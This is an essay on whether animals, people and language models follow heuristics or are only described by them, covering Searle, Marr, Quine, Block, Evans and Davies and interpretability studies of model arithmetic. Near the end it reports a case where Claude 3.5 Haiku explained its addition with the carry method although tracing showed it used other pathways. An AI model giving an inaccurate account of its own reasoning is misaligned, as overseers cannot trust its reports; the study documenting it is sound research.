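# Following a heuristic or only being described by one: falling rocks, animals and genuine reasoning

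## A falling stone, a dog catching a ball, and the question they raise

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually solves some type of problem and saves effort by ignoring part of the available information. Psychologists and biologists explain much behaviour by saying that a person, a bird or an ant uses one. Philosophers of mind ask what would make such a statement true. It may describe a process inside the animal, or it may only be a convenient description of what the animal does, as an equation describes the path of a falling stone although nobody supposes that the stone knows the equation. The question is part of a wider debate in philosophy and cognitive science about what it takes to follow a rule, to have a model of the world, and to reason.

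In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), the American philosopher John Searle compared the two kinds of case, starting with his dog, Ludwig. When someone bounces a tennis ball off a wall, Ludwig can usually leap so that his mouth and the ball reach the same point together, though he sometimes misses. On the account that Searle took to be standard in cognitive science, Ludwig's brain turns a flat pattern on the retina into a three-dimensional representation of the scene, then computes the jump. Written as a rule, this computation is complicated. The ball leaves the wall at the angle at which it struck, then follows a parabola whose shape depends on the impact speed, the ball's elasticity and air drag, and Ludwig must put his mouth somewhere on that parabola. Searle remarked that one would give these instructions to an engineer building a robot dog. They would predict what Ludwig does, but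 they leave out the fact that he is a conscious animal trying to catch something.

The second case is a stone that falls off a cliff, and it enters as a challenge to the method behind the first.

### Three levels of explanation

The method comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He illustrated the levels with a supermarket cash register.

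The top level is the task, which covers what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should affect the total. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level is the algorithm and the representation it works on. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which can vary a great deal while the algorithm stays the same. For example, a child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's circuits.

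Searle's complaint was that almost anything fits this scheme, the stone included.

| Level | Cash register | Ludwig | Falling stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Add up the prices | Bring mouth and ball to one place at one time | Cover the distance S = ½gt² in time t |
| Algorithm | Add digits from the right and carry | Steps from retinal pattern to muscle commands | "Steps" that match distance to time |
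| Implementation | Gears or circuits | Neurons and muscles | Rock, earth and air |

In the formula, S is the distance fallen, t is the time since release and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Searle said that if the stone is an information-processing system, then everything is, so calling Ludwig one tells us nothing about him.

Marr's own text gives some grounds for resisting the last column. His top level explains why the operation suits the goal, but the stone has no goal that a different law of falling would serve worse. His middle level requires a representation, by which he meant a system of symbols with rules for combining them. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or as 100101 in binary, and each form makes some facts about the number easy to read off and others hard. The stone's distance from the cliff top, however, does not stand for anything.

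Searle knew the reply that a computation can describe the stone, but that the stone does not carry it out because it has no representations to carry it out on. He thought that defenders of this reply still had to explain what a representation is. If they call the pattern on Ludwig's retina information, they must say what fact about the pattern makes it information, and what the information is. He had searched the literature for a definition that did this and found none. The stone does not refute Marr, but anyone who explains Ludwig in Marr's way must name something that the dog has and the stone lacks, and that does not depend on how we choose to describe them.

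### Timing the stone

Searle then described a use for the stone. Suppose a person at the top of the cliff wants to know its height, and has a stopwatch and the formula. She drops the stone and sees it land after 3 seconds. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, the height is ½ × 9.8 × 3², or about 44 metres. Searle called the stone, in this use, a simple analog computer, meaning one that uses a continuously varying physical quantity instead of digits.

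Timing the stone did not change its fall, which would have taken the same 3 seconds if nobody had watched. But now a person who knows the law is using the reading on her watch to work out the cliff's height, and she can make mistakes. If she stops the watch a fifth of a second late, she gets 50 metres. If she drops a ball of crumpled paper instead, air resistance slows it and she overestimates the height again. The paper still falls exactly according to the laws of physics, and the mistake is only in using it to measure the cliff.

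Searle concluded that the computation exists only relative to the person, and he extended the point to pocket calculators and commercial computers. He also gave a simpler example. There are three cows in one field and two in the next, whatever anyone thinks about it, but if a farmer counts them to find the sum of three and two, the farmer does the adding.

Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and colleagues (2013) drew a similar but more exact line in *When does a physical system compute?* They held that a physical system computes when something encodes abstract data into it, lets it run and decodes the result. Without the encoding and decoding, the same physical changes are not a computation. Searle's example fits this standard slightly awkwardly, because his climber decodes a result but encodes nothing. The cliff supplies the height, so what she does looks more like a measurement than a computation.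 The stone would qualify more clearly if she started with a number, let the stone fall for that many seconds and measured the drop to learn half of g times the square of the number.

Horsman and colleagues also denied that bringing in a user makes computation a matter of opinion. Whether a student is entering sums into a calculator and reading off the answers is a fact that a bystander can check. If a cat walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, the bystander has good reason to say that the cat was not solving the equation.

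Others look for the difference in the object itself, without reference to a user. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, emphatically denied that a rock computes its trajectory and called the idea an "observer-side projection". He contrasted the rock with the billiard-ball computer, in which walls and timing constrain the balls so that their collisions carry out logical operations. A ball rolling across a table is not a logic gate, but it can be part of one in this arrangement. The dispute continues. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the view that computation depends on an outside interpreter, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that labels may depend on an observer while the underlying causal structure does not.

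### What counts as a heuristic

"Heuristic" comes from Greek and means "serving to find out". The mathematician George Polya used it for methods that help someone to find a proof, as opposed to checking one. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky linked it to error, and "heuristics and biases" became a single phrase. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, wanted to undo that association. They defined heuristics as "efficient cognitive processes that ignore information", and argued that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate as well as quicker. A peahen, for instance, inspects only three or four of the males on display and picks the one with the most eyespots.

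Behavioural biologists speak of rules of thumb, which Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, treated as roughly the same thing as heuristics. One of their examples is an ant, *Leptothorax albipennis*, that judges the floor area of a crack in a rock before the colony moves in. The ant wanders inside for a fixed period, laying a scent trail, then leaves. On a second visit it takes a different irregular path, and the more often it crosses the old trail, the smaller the crack. In nests of half the area, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often, where a perfect gauge would have given 2.

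The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, used the term more broadly. For him, a heuristic is roughly a rule of thumb for solving a type of problem, which a creature may apply consciously or unconsciously, and which is fast, easy and reliable enough to be useful. For example, sniffing food to find out whether it has gone off sometimes fails, but it is cheaper than a laboratory test. He found heuristics in cognition of every sort, "human, animal, and artificial", and deliberately gave no precise definition. But he held that we need experiments to find out which heuristic we use, if any, and that would make little sense if the word only reflected how an observer likes to describe things.

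All these accounts assume that there is a problem to solve and that a solution can be better or worse. Ludwig can miss the ball and the ant can misjudge the crack, but the stone cannot miss the ground. This distinction is harder to apply to cases in between. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a copepod, a tiny planktonic crustacean, swimming between two lamps. It takes the path it would take if each lamp pulled on it with a force proportional to the lamp's brightness divided by the square of its distance. The copepod does this by turning to catch the most light on a flat eye, but someone who knew only the path might well class it with the stone, because the rule resembles the law of gravitation. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer also note that many seeds germinate in spring warmth only after weeks of winter cold, that some insects show a strikingly similar requirement before they emerge, and that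 one algorithm might describe both. Few people would say that the seed is solving a problem, and it is not obvious why we should say that the insect is.

Good performance does not show that an animal is following a heuristic either. In *Do Dogs Know Calculus?*, the mathematician Timothy Pennings (2003) threw a ball into Lake Michigan, some way along the shore, and measured where his corgi, Elvis, left the beach to swim for it. Elvis ran at 6.4 metres per second and swam at 0.91. At those speeds, the fastest route enters the water 0.144 metres short of the point on the shore nearest the ball for each metre that the ball lies out. Elvis came close to this over 35 throws. The ratios in Pennings's table average about 0.17, so he tended to enter the water slightly early. Pennings studied only one dog, ran no statistical test and left out the couple of throws on which Elvis jumped straight in,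 but the fit is still good enough to be puzzling. Pennings thought that Elvis does none of the calculations, and likened him to soap bubbles, which minimise their surface area. Nobody thinks that a bubble does this by following a rule of thumb, so evidence that Elvis follows one has to come from something other than his near-perfect route.

### Facts that depend on an observer

Searle's terms for sorting such cases are "observer-independent" and "observer-relative". An object in his pocket has a certain mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks or does, so these features are observer-independent. Being a ten-pound note is an observer-relative feature of the same object, because it depends on people treating the object as money.

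He warned against taking "observer-relative" to mean "arbitrary" or "unreal". A thing is a knife only relative to people who make and use it as one, but they cannot use just anything as a knife. Their treating it as a knife is also an observer-independent fact about them, like the student's use of the calculator, which a bystander can check. Observer-relative things can also figure in good causal explanations. A rise in American interest rates can increase the dollar's value, even though dollars exist only because people accept them.

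The same division applies to talk about minds. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought or a sentence is about something, and Searle distinguished three ways of ascribing it. A woman who knows the way to San Jose has intrinsic information, which does not depend on anyone interpreting it. A book of directions to San Jose also literally contains information, but that information is derived because it depends on people who can read. Searle counted the claim that tree rings contain information about the age of the tree as an as-if ascription, like saying that a lawn is thirsty. The rings vary with the years, and a person who knows that can infer the tree's age, but the rings are not about its age. He accepted that "information" has a second sense, in which people say that DNA contains it, and considered this sense harmless so long as nobody confuses it with the intentional one.

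Someone who says that the stone is working out when to land is therefore making an as-if ascription. The answer of 44 metres has a meaning derived from the climber, while Ludwig's wanting the ball is intrinsic to Ludwig. The statement that Ludwig computes a parabola is harder to classify. Searle thought that the rule merely describes Ludwig's jump and does not guide it, but his opponents in cognitive science disagree. His scheme sorts cases well once one knows which creatures have wants and beliefs of their own. Searle took it as plain that Ludwig has them, but he offered no test that would settle the question for a crustacean such as a copepod.

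### Three separate questions

It is tempting to ask just what the dog has that the stone lacks. But there are at least three things one might be asking about:

- **A rule.** Does a rule help to produce the behaviour, or does the behaviour only fit it?
- **A model.** Is there some inner structure that corresponds to part of the surroundings, and does the animal use it to predict or plan?
- **Reasoning.** Does the animal draw inferences, in the sense of coming to accept one thing because of other things that it accepts?

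The climber with the stopwatch is the easy case because the answer to each question is yes. She applies a formula, she has an idea of how the stone gathers speed, and she believes that the cliff is 44 metres high because she believes the law and the reading on her watch. With animals, the answers may well differ from one question to the next. A copepod could steer by a rule with nothing inside it that corresponds to the position of the lamps. A dog might have a usable model of how balls bounce off walls, and jump based on it, without ever drawing a conclusion from a premise. If experiments found that Ludwig catches balls by a simple visual trick, we would learn a good deal about the rule, but he might still know where the wall is.

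## Fitting a rule and being guided by one

A rule can be true of an animal's behaviour without helping to produce it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) distinguished rules that *fit* behaviour from rules that *guide* it. He imagined two schools in Denmark. The boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the boys at the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The books contain different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers who never opened either book.

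For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it truly describes it, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. A falling stone's motion fits the law of falling bodies. Searle and others call behaviour *rule-described* when it fits a rule, whether or not the rule helps produce it, and *rule-guided* when the system's having the rule helps produce it.

According to Quine, a rule guides someone only if that person knows it and can state it. The Danish boys meet this standard, but few people would meet it for their native language, and no ant could meet it for the rule of thumb by which it judges the size of a crack. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in an intermediate kind of guidance, in which speakers heed rules that they cannot put into words. The claim that an animal uses a heuristic usually assumes this intermediate kind too, and Quine's question to Chomsky about what evidence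 could support such a claim applies here as well.

### Two rules that fit equally well

One grammar builds the sentence "Ann likes Bob" by joining "Ann likes" to "Bob", and another by joining "Ann" to "likes Bob". If the two grammars allow all the same sentences, no list of sentences that speakers accept or reject will favour either of them. Chomsky held that one of them is nevertheless the grammar that speakers have in mind. Quine did not deny this. He granted that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, because there is no limit to the sentences they can produce, but he asked what it would mean for them to have one such habit rather than an equivalent one.

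Asking speakers whether "Ann likes" is a real part of the sentence does not help, because they would need to know what makes a part real, which is what the linguist was trying to find out. Quine thought that the changes and inferences speakers are ready to make might be a better guide. For instance, English speakers say "Ann likes Bob, and so does Carol", where "does" stands in for "likes Bob", and they have no equally handy word for "Ann likes". That is some evidence for grouping "likes" with "Bob", though a critic could probably add a rule to the other grammar that gives the same result. According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general view is that Chomsky answered Quine. King disagrees, but thinks that an approach from the philosopher Michael Devitt can accept Quine's criticism without wrecking Chomsky's kind of linguistics.

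The same problem arises outside grammar. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Budding also recounts a real case from 2019, in which a vision model labelled pictures of horses correctly because they all carried the same watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the watermark too, so the model's good scores did not reveal that it was not using the horse at all.

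An unusual case can distinguish between rules like these. One could show the first network a floppy-eared animal with slitted pupils, or the second a horse without a watermark. Much of the experimental work on animal heuristics uses this method, and it is often enough to rule out a bad hypothesis. But Budding points out that a new case only narrows down which rules describe the behaviour, and does not identify anything inside the system that causes it. If two rules agree in every possible case, as Quine's grammars do, this method cannot distinguish between them.

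### What following a rule involves

Searle used driving in Britain as an example of two rules that fit one behaviour. He said that he follows the rule "Drive on the left". British cars have the steering wheel on the right, so the rule "Keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would predict his driving just as well, but he does not follow it. If he did, he would drive into oncoming traffic in a car from France, which has the wheel on the left. Searle explained that a rule has an "aspectual shape", meaning that it presents what it is about in a particular way. "Left" and "wheel nearest the centre" pick out the same side of the road in different ways, and only "left" plays a part in producing his driving.

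Searle listed aspectual shape as one of eight features of rule-following. The table compares these features with a heuristic that the animal could never become conscious of. The last column gives an assessment more generous than Searle's.

| Feature of the rule | Driving on the left | A heuristic that could never be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Its content helps to cause the behaviour | The driver steers left because of it | Possible |
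| It sets a standard of right and wrong for the agent | Drifting to the right is a mistake in the driver's own eyes | Doubtful |
| It has one aspectual shape | "Left", not "wheel nearest the centre" | Possible, if something fixes it |
| The agent is or could be conscious of it | The driver can call it to mind | Impossible by definition |
| The agent has the concepts it uses | The driver knows what left is | Usually not |
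| The agent can choose to break it | The driver could swerve right | No |
| Other considerations can modify it | The driver goes round a pothole | In part |
| It operates in real time | It applies while the driver drives | Possible |

Searle thought that unconscious rules of the kind Marr's followers propose clearly have only two of these features, causal role and aspectual shape. He doubted that they could have even those without the other six. He asked in what sense his dog Ludwig could literally be following a rule that mentions a coefficient of elasticity, since Ludwig has no concept of one and could never become aware of the rule.

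The list fits a heuristic better than it fits Ludwig's parabola. Searle complained that the supposed computations seem to happen instantaneously, but the ant's method for judging a crack takes two visits and a good deal of walking. An alarm could presumably interrupt the ant, but being interrupted is not the same as having a reason to make an exception. It is harder to say whether the ant has a standard of right and wrong. It can misjudge the area, but that doesn't make the error a mistake from the ant's point of view. Choice and conscious access are missing.

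Many human heuristics are unconscious only in the sense that people aren't thinking about them. A person who sniffs the milk before pouring it may do so out of habit, but she could state the rule, see the point of it and decide to ignore it. Her case has all eight features, so Searle does not object to it. He objects to rules that could not become conscious even in principle, which include most of the rules biologists attribute to ants and many of those psychologists attribute to human vision. Defining "following a rule" to require all eight features would still leave open whether an unconscious rule can have a causal role and a definite content, which is all that being guided by a rule requires.

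### Does a mental rule have to be accessible to consciousness?

In a 1990 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Searle argued that it does. He called his conclusion the Connection Principle. The philosopher Ned Block, in a commentary in the same issue, set out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Every mental state has an aspectual shape. Wanting water, for example, is not the same as wanting H₂O.
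2. Nothing makes it a fact that a state has one aspectual shape and not another unless the state is conscious or could become so.
3. So every mental state is conscious or could become so.

On Searle's argument, an unconscious rule in the visual system is not a mental rule, however well it predicts what the animal sees. Block remarked that few cognitive scientists would mind losing the word "mental". They do care that such states represent something, and Searle's argument casts doubt on that too.

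Block focused on what "could become" means here. Searle had to allow for mental states that something prevents from ever reaching consciousness, and he described people who want water but can never become aware of wanting it. As Block understood him, their desire still counts as accessible in principle because they are in the brain state that in us goes with a conscious desire for water.

Block gives an example from English pronunciation. In many dialects, "finger" has a hard "ng" and "singer" a soft one. The speech of people who use these dialects fits a rule that "ng" is soft in "nger" words formed from a verb ending in "ng", and hard in other "nger" words. If they learn that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call a person who does it a "blinger", with a soft "ng". They had never heard the word, so they cannot have memorised its pronunciation. Yet most of them could not state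 the rule and have never been aware of using it.

Block imagined other people who are aware of using the rule. A particular brain state accompanies their use of it, and we are in the same brain state when we talk. By the reasoning applied to the people who want water without being aware of it, something is merely blocking our awareness, so the rule is accessible to us in principle. One could tell a similar story about any unconscious rule a cognitive scientist proposes, and the Connection Principle would then exclude nothing. Searle might answer that our brains, unlike those of Block's imaginary people, have no means of making us aware of the rule. But the brains of the people who want water also have no means of making them aware of their desire, and Searle had counted that desire as a mental state.

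Block admitted that the evidence for an inner "singer" rule is not strong. The "blinger" example rules out only a memorised list and a few rival rules. He was objecting to Searle's attempt to exclude the rule before anyone had investigated.

He also asked what Searle meant by "conscious". If a state is conscious when a person can reason with it and report it, then consciousness depends on how the state connects to other parts of the mind, and it is hard to see why the state's content should depend on those connections. If a state is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, Searle needed to show that there is nothing it is like to be in these rule-states, and people's failure to report them doesn't show that. Block cited a 1973 experiment by Lackner and Garrett, in which people heard a different programme in each ear and attended to one of them. They could say little about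 the unattended programme beyond superficial features such as whether the voice was a man's or a woman's, but its content affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following.

Searle replied that he meant only awareness or sentience, which comes in degrees. He said that a driver on "automatic pilot" is dimly aware of the road, because otherwise the driver would crash. That is a fair answer about the driver, but it does not help with the "singer" example. The Connection Principle still needs an account of "in principle" that includes blocked desires and excludes pronunciation rules, and Block gave good reason to doubt that there is one.

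### Matching the rule to causes inside

If a rule need not be accessible to consciousness, something else must determine whether a system has that rule rather than an equivalent one. The British philosophers Gareth Evans (1981) and Martin Davies (1987) proposed that the system's internal causal structure determines this. The blog essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) reviews their proposal and the objections to it.

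Evans's example is a language with 10 names and 10 predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald" or "Harry is happy", so there are 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, as a list of 100 entries. Another might have a rule for each name, a rule for each predicate and a rule for combining them. Both speakers understand each sentence the same way, so Quine would say that the list and the rules fit them both.

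Evans thought we could tell the two speakers apart by how they learn and lose parts of the language. Suppose both learn an eleventh name from the sentence "Kate is bald". The speaker with the list can then understand only that new sentence, while the speaker with the rules can understand ten, including "Kate is happy", which she has never heard. In principle, she could have learned the original language from all ten sentences about John and one about each of the other nine people, which makes 19 sentences, while the speaker with the list needed all 100.

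Brain damage would also affect the two speakers differently. In a ten-by-ten grid of the sentences, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, damage to the rule for "John" would remove a whole row, and damage to the rule for "bald" a whole column. The speaker with the list would lose single squares. If she lost ten at random, the chance of their forming a complete row or column would be about one in 870 billion. So a single patient who lost every sentence about John and nothing else would be very good evidence of a separate cause for "John".

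Davies noticed that patterns of loss can still mislead. He imagined a speaker who has only the list but stores its entries in a ten-by-ten array of memory cells that need two nutrients, one supplied along the rows and the other down the columns. A failure in the supply wipes out a whole row or column. This speaker then loses sentences in the same pattern as the speaker with the rules, although the pattern has nothing to do with what the cells store. Davies therefore added revision to the evidence. If "John" comes to name somebody else, the speaker with the rules changes the meaning of ten sentences by changing one rule, whereas the speaker with the array has to correct ten entries.

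He hoped that revision could separate much closer rivals as well. The speaker has 21 rules if the rule for combining is separate, and 20 if combining is built into each predicate's rule. In his 1987 paper, Davies held that this 5 per cent difference can matter, because the two sets of rules predict different patterns of change. The 2020 essay questions whether revision is as reliable a test as Davies supposed, since someone might invent a mechanism that mimics its pattern too. That seems right, but it is a familiar kind of worry about evidence, and new tests can be devised for each rival mechanism.

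A more serious question is whether a system whose behaviour matches a rule is following that rule. Searle discussed a reflex that keeps a person's view steady by turning the eyes against each movement of the head. It fits the rule "Move the eyes equal and opposite to the head". Davies held that the system tacitly knows this rule only if its inputs and outputs represent the speeds of head and eye, and a single cause explains all the movements that the rule covers. Searle accepted the common cause but denied that anything follows a rule. He said that the eyes move because of how the nerves connect, and that animals whose eyes move in this way see better and survive, much as fish have a useful shape without aiming at it.

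The falling stone's falls all conform to one law and have one cause, so it easily meets Davies's condition about causes. If it doesn't follow a rule, that must be because it has no representations. We can therefore use a match in causes to identify which rule a system has if its inner states represent something, but not to show that they do. The philosopher Crispin Wright had a similar doubt about Evans's example, where the match might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the shapes of words and not to their meanings. Alexander Miller's chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends Davies against Wright.

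Evans did not claim that tacit knowledge is a kind of belief. A rat's "belief" that a food is poisonous amounts only to avoiding that food after being sickened by it. A person who believes the same thing may avoid the food, warn her family about it, take tiny doses to build up resistance or feed it to an enemy. Tacit knowledge of a grammar is like the rat's state, because it serves only for speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that it is not knowledge at all. That may well be correct, but rule-guidance does not require knowledge. It requires that having the rule helps to produce the behaviour, which is true of the speaker with 21 rules but not of the speaker with the list.

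### How language models add

Researchers can switch off any component of an artificial network, measure the effect and switch it on again, whereas nobody can damage a person's brain one rule at a time to see which sentences are lost. Davies denied that the networks of his day could have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can meet his conditions for it. In one of her examples, researchers altered a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that it pointed to Berlin. When asked for walking directions to the tower, the model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. The single change had spread to other sentences that depend on the same fact, as a revision of tacit knowledge should.

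Addition makes a cleaner test because there are several known ways to do it. A model might memorise sums, as Evans's first speaker memorised sentences. It might add digits from the right and carry, or it might do something else that gives the same answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models from 2021 to 2024, chiefly Meta's Llama 3 8B, on bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". They recorded the model's internal activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied it into the run on the first problem one component at a time. A component mattered if copying it moved the answer from 158 towards 38. The set of components they identified this way accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 of the simple units called neurons, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough.

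Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Others respond to patterns such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them each make 158 a little more likely. Nikankin and colleagues called this method a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems to which that type applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

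The name "heuristic" fits its ordinary meaning here, since each neuron ignores most of the information about the problem and is still useful. The pattern of loss is also evidence against both of the obvious alternatives. A model with a memorised table would lose individual sums, and a model that had lost the ability to carry would fail on sums that need a carry. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the types themselves, from patterns that people recognise easily. Llama 3 also reads any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it never receives the separate digits that carrying works on. The researchers accept that a model that reads digits one by one might add differently.

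A newer study comes closer to Quine's puzzle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a model from July 2024, questions such as which month comes six months after August. Two rules give the right answer. One is to move six places round a circle of twelve months. The other is to add 8 and 6, then convert 14 into February. The model uses the second rule, even though its internal states for the months form a circle, which gave some reason to expect the first.

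For evidence, Feucht and colleagues copied activity from the middle of a run on "six months after August" into a run on an unrelated sum. The model tended to answer 14 or sometimes, oddly, 114, and never answered with a month. These two kinds of answer made up over 60 per cent of cases. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but activity copied from them produced different numbers, which should not happen if the model were moving round a circle of twelve. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, produced February.

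Some of the model's mistakes also fitted this account. It often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the answer is June. In 63 per cent of trials on the months questions it got wrong, the copied activity still gave the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those trials the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month. A list of right and wrong answers would not have revealed this. Evans wanted this kind of evidence, in which one part of a procedure fails while another survives.

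The model's addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer. It also uses them for weekdays and hours. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent. The neurons work in groups, each of which computes a remainder. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company behind the study, gives the example of 6 + 8. One group finds a remainder of 0 when the answer is divided by 2, another finds 4 when it is divided by 5, another finds 4 when it is divided by 10, and so on until only 14 fits.

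This does not obviously contradict the bag of heuristics. A neuron that responds to even numbers could appear in either account, and several such neurons working together may amount to something close to a general method. The 2026 study also has gaps. To change the model's answers by adjusting the remainders directly, the researchers had to amplify them to about ten times their normal strength, so Goodfire calls the explanation incomplete. The researchers also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. Both studies concern small models that were old by late 2026, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models add in the same way.

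Researchers at Anthropic had found a similar division of labour in 2025 in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from late 2024. Given 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another takes the final digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum must end in 5. Together they give 95. The component for "6 and 9" is also active in text with no written sum. For example, it helps to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of that volume. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a good example of Davies's condition about causes, because one component helps to produce many different transitions that all fit the same small rule.

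The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the model's activity on that longer exchange, they found the same two pathways as before. The schoolbook rule fits the answer, and the model can state the rule, but the rule did not produce the answer. The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add separately. Quine treated the ability to state a rule as necessary but not sufficient for being guided by it, and this case shows why it is not sufficient. People's reports need checking too. Searle granted in 1990 that our knowledge of our own conscious states is rather imperfect, citing work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. So if a person says that she carried the one, her report is evidence about the rule she followed, but it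 could be wrong.

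## The argument that computation exists only relative to an observer

The experiments on how language models add depend on the assumption that a system really runs one procedure and not another, and that researchers can find out which. Searle denied this for every procedure that nobody consciously carries out. He gave his reasons in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, and repeated them in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In his earlier thought experiment, the Chinese Room, a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. He meant it to show that running a program is not enough for having a mind. At the time he took for granted that computers at least manipulate symbols by rules, but he withdrew that assumption in 1990.

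His argument runs as follows. The last two steps extend it to heuristics and are not Searle's own.

1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to formal rules.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property. A thing is a symbol only because some agent uses or interprets it as one.
3. So people assign computation to a physical system, and do not discover it there.
4. So no brain intrinsically runs an algorithm, though anyone may describe it as running one.
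5. A heuristic is an algorithm.
6. So no animal intrinsically uses a heuristic.

Searle thought that the sentence "The brain is a digital computer" had no clear sense, not that it was false. He thought the same of asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book. He also thought it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain, as it can simulate the weather. If the argument extends to heuristics, a biologist can still say that an ant uses a rule of thumb, and can use that description to predict the ant's behaviour, but the biologist will not be describing anything that happens in the ant.

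### Assigning the symbols

Searle defended the premise about symbols by comparing computers with carburettors. Engineers can make a carburettor out of brass or steel, but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. The definition of a computer includes no such effect, so anything can be a computer if somebody can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Defenders of the computer model of the mind had described computers made of water pipes, of trained pigeons, and of cats, mice and cheese. Searle thought that this should have worried them, because it means that nothing in the physics makes a state a 0 or a 1.

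Suppose, for example, that an electronic gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. What it computes depends on whether high or low voltage counts as 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
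| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

A logic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high represents 1 and low represents 0. If the assignment is reversed, the same gate computes "or". Nothing about the wiring makes one reading more correct than the other.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, takes this kind of choice to be the sound core of Searle's argument, though he dislikes the way Searle put it. On his view, whether a machine computes depends on its makers having matched its electrical states to digits, not on anyone observing it or believing that it computes. He compares this with a central bank's decision to issue a note, after which there is a right answer to whether the note is money. He concludes that computers literally compute, but that this is not a fact of natural science. If we come to say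 that natural systems compute as well, we will have extended the concept, perhaps for good reasons, rather than discovered something about those systems.

That still leaves room for discovery. Engineers decided which voltages count as 1s in the chips that run Llama 3.1, but nobody assigned remainders to the 28 neurons the model's addition depends on. Researchers found that correspondence by experiment.

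The step from "not a physical property" to "exists only because of an agent" is much weaker. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complained that Searle used "intrinsic" in three senses. Sometimes a feature is intrinsic if a system's lower-level physical properties determine it, sometimes if physical terms can define it, and most often if it is real and not merely as-if. But a feature can be real even if physical terms can't define it. Physicists can't define a heart in terms of particles and fields, yet hearts pumped blood before anyone treated them as pumps. Preston makes the same criticism, adding that waterfowl flew in V-formations long before anyone had the letter V.

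Genes are a harder case for Searle because they involve something like a code. In DNA, groups of three chemical units, called bases, correspond to the amino acids from which a cell builds proteins. White points out in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* that nothing in the nature of a triplet ties it to a particular amino acid, so the pairing is arbitrary, much like that of voltages with digits. But no observer made it, and once it was established, natural selection favoured keeping it, because a standard scheme makes it easier to produce viable genetic variants. Searle could reply that the triplets are not really symbols, and that DNA contains information only in the second, harmless sense that he allowed. But then biologists could use that sense for heuristics too, and an ant's rule of thumb might be as real as the genetic code even if neither contains a symbol in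 Searle's sense.

### Who reads the symbols?

In Marr's account, vision ends with a three-dimensional description of the scene, and Searle asked who reads it. If some part of the brain does, that part seems to need a mind of its own. Philosophers call such a part a homunculus, or little man, and an explanation that relies on one leaves the homunculus's own mind unexplained.

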